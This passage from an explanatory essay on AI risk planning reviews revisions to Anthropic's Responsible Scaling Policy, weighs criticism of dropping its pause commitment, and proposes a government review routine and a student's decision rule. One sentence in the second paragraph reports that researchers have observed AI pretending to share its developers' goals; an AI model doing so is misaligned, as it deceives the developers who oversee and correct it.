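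| March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it develops models at the current one | Dangerous abilities don't arrive neatly grouped into levels |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause whenever its safeguards fall short | If careful companies pause alone, the least careful set the pace |
| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress does not meet the AI research threshold, even if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be | Such progress might continue without accelerating |

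The February change drew the most criticism. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that many people had relied on the old promises in important decisions. Some critics suggest another test, imagining what people would have promised in 2020. People then might well have agreed to pause if an AI pretended to share its developers' goals. Researchers have since seen AI do this, and development has continued.

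One reply is that some early thresholds deserved to change. In 2024, Karnofsky expected that many of the tests and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived within a year or two. A company that keeps a useless test just to be consistent wastes effort it could spend on a real danger. This is a good defence of the October 2024 changes, and possibly of the July 2026 change, since Anthropic admits that the AI research threshold has been difficult to define.

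Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, because a pause by one company may give the lead to another, but it is not a strong defence of dropping the pause. The company acknowledged when it changed the rule that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky had already suggested a narrower solution, an escape clause that would release a company from its promises if a competitor that ignored them was close to building more capable AI. Anthropic could have kept the pause with such a clause, though it would then have had to judge how close its competitors were.

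Supporters can also point out that triggers lead to useful preparation even when they don't lead to a pause. Anthropic has said that its earlier policy forced its security and safety teams to hire much faster. It also publishes changes to its policy, so outsiders can see when it has weakened a rule. A government can therefore use these policies for information and safeguards, but it should not count on a voluntary promise to pause. Karnofsky himself expected that regulation, and probably international coordination, would eventually have to replace voluntary commitments.

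Whoever writes a trigger can make it harder to change at a convenient moment. They can require several months' notice before a weaker rule takes effect, keep the old rule for models already in training, and require the consent of someone who doesn't profit from the change. Anthropic's July revision took effect a week before the date as of which METR considered whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. The timing may be a coincidence, but a notice period would have removed the doubt about it.

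### A review routine

How often to check depends on how fast AI is improving. A planner may learn of a change only at the next review, so the lead time should include the longest gap between reviews. For a law that takes 24 months and a four-month doubling time, checking every three months lowers the trigger from 2.6 hours to 1.6, and checking once a year lowers it to 20 minutes. Sarma and colleagues likewise think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s.

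Reviews can also be tied to progress instead of dates. In 2024 Anthropic decided to test its models thoroughly after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made since training. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes about six months. At twice that pace, it takes three. The company now publishes a full risk report every three to six months.

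For a government preparing the testing law, a reasonable routine might be:

| What to check | How often | Result that changes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of time horizons, measured with tasks that current AI still fails | Every three months | AI has passed the recalculated trigger, so add a faster measure |
| Progress of the law | Every three months | A delay of one doubling time halves the trigger, so prepare temporary rules |
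| Speed of research inside AI companies | With each company or outside report, and at least every six months | An outside evaluator finds that progress has doubled in pace, so halve the assumed doubling time |
| The danger level | Every six months, and after any serious incident | A less capable AI than expected causes harm, so lower the trigger in proportion |
| The tests | After each major release | The best AI passes most of the hardest tasks, so treat its score as a minimum and commission harder ones |
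| Compute thresholds | Every year | A model below the threshold shows dangerous abilities, so lower it or add a capability test |
| Hiring and wages | Every month | Hiring falls by an amount fixed in advance, so release the prepared help for workers |

Each row needs a named official with the authority and budget to act. The official should record the result even when nothing changes, so a later reviewer can tell whether the government missed a warning or saw it and chose to wait.

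The routine should also specify which results would justify relaxing the plan. For example, if doubling times stayed above seven months for two reviews in a row, the government could postpone a burdensome restriction while continuing less burdensome preparations. Requiring two reviews prevents a single weaker-than-expected model from undoing the plan. Where acting late is much worse than acting early, one review should be enough to tighten the plan.

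A student can use a simpler version, perhaps once a term, but a forecast that would have stopped her from starting a degree may not justify quitting when she is close to finishing. In the earlier example, she should take a job instead of starting a five-year PhD if she thinks transformative AI is more than 50% likely to arrive before she finishes, because the five years of work she would give up are worth half as much as the benefit she would get from finishing the degree in time. With a year left, she would give up only one year of work, worth a tenth as much as that benefit, so she should leave only if she thinks transformative AI is more than 90% likely to arrive within the year.
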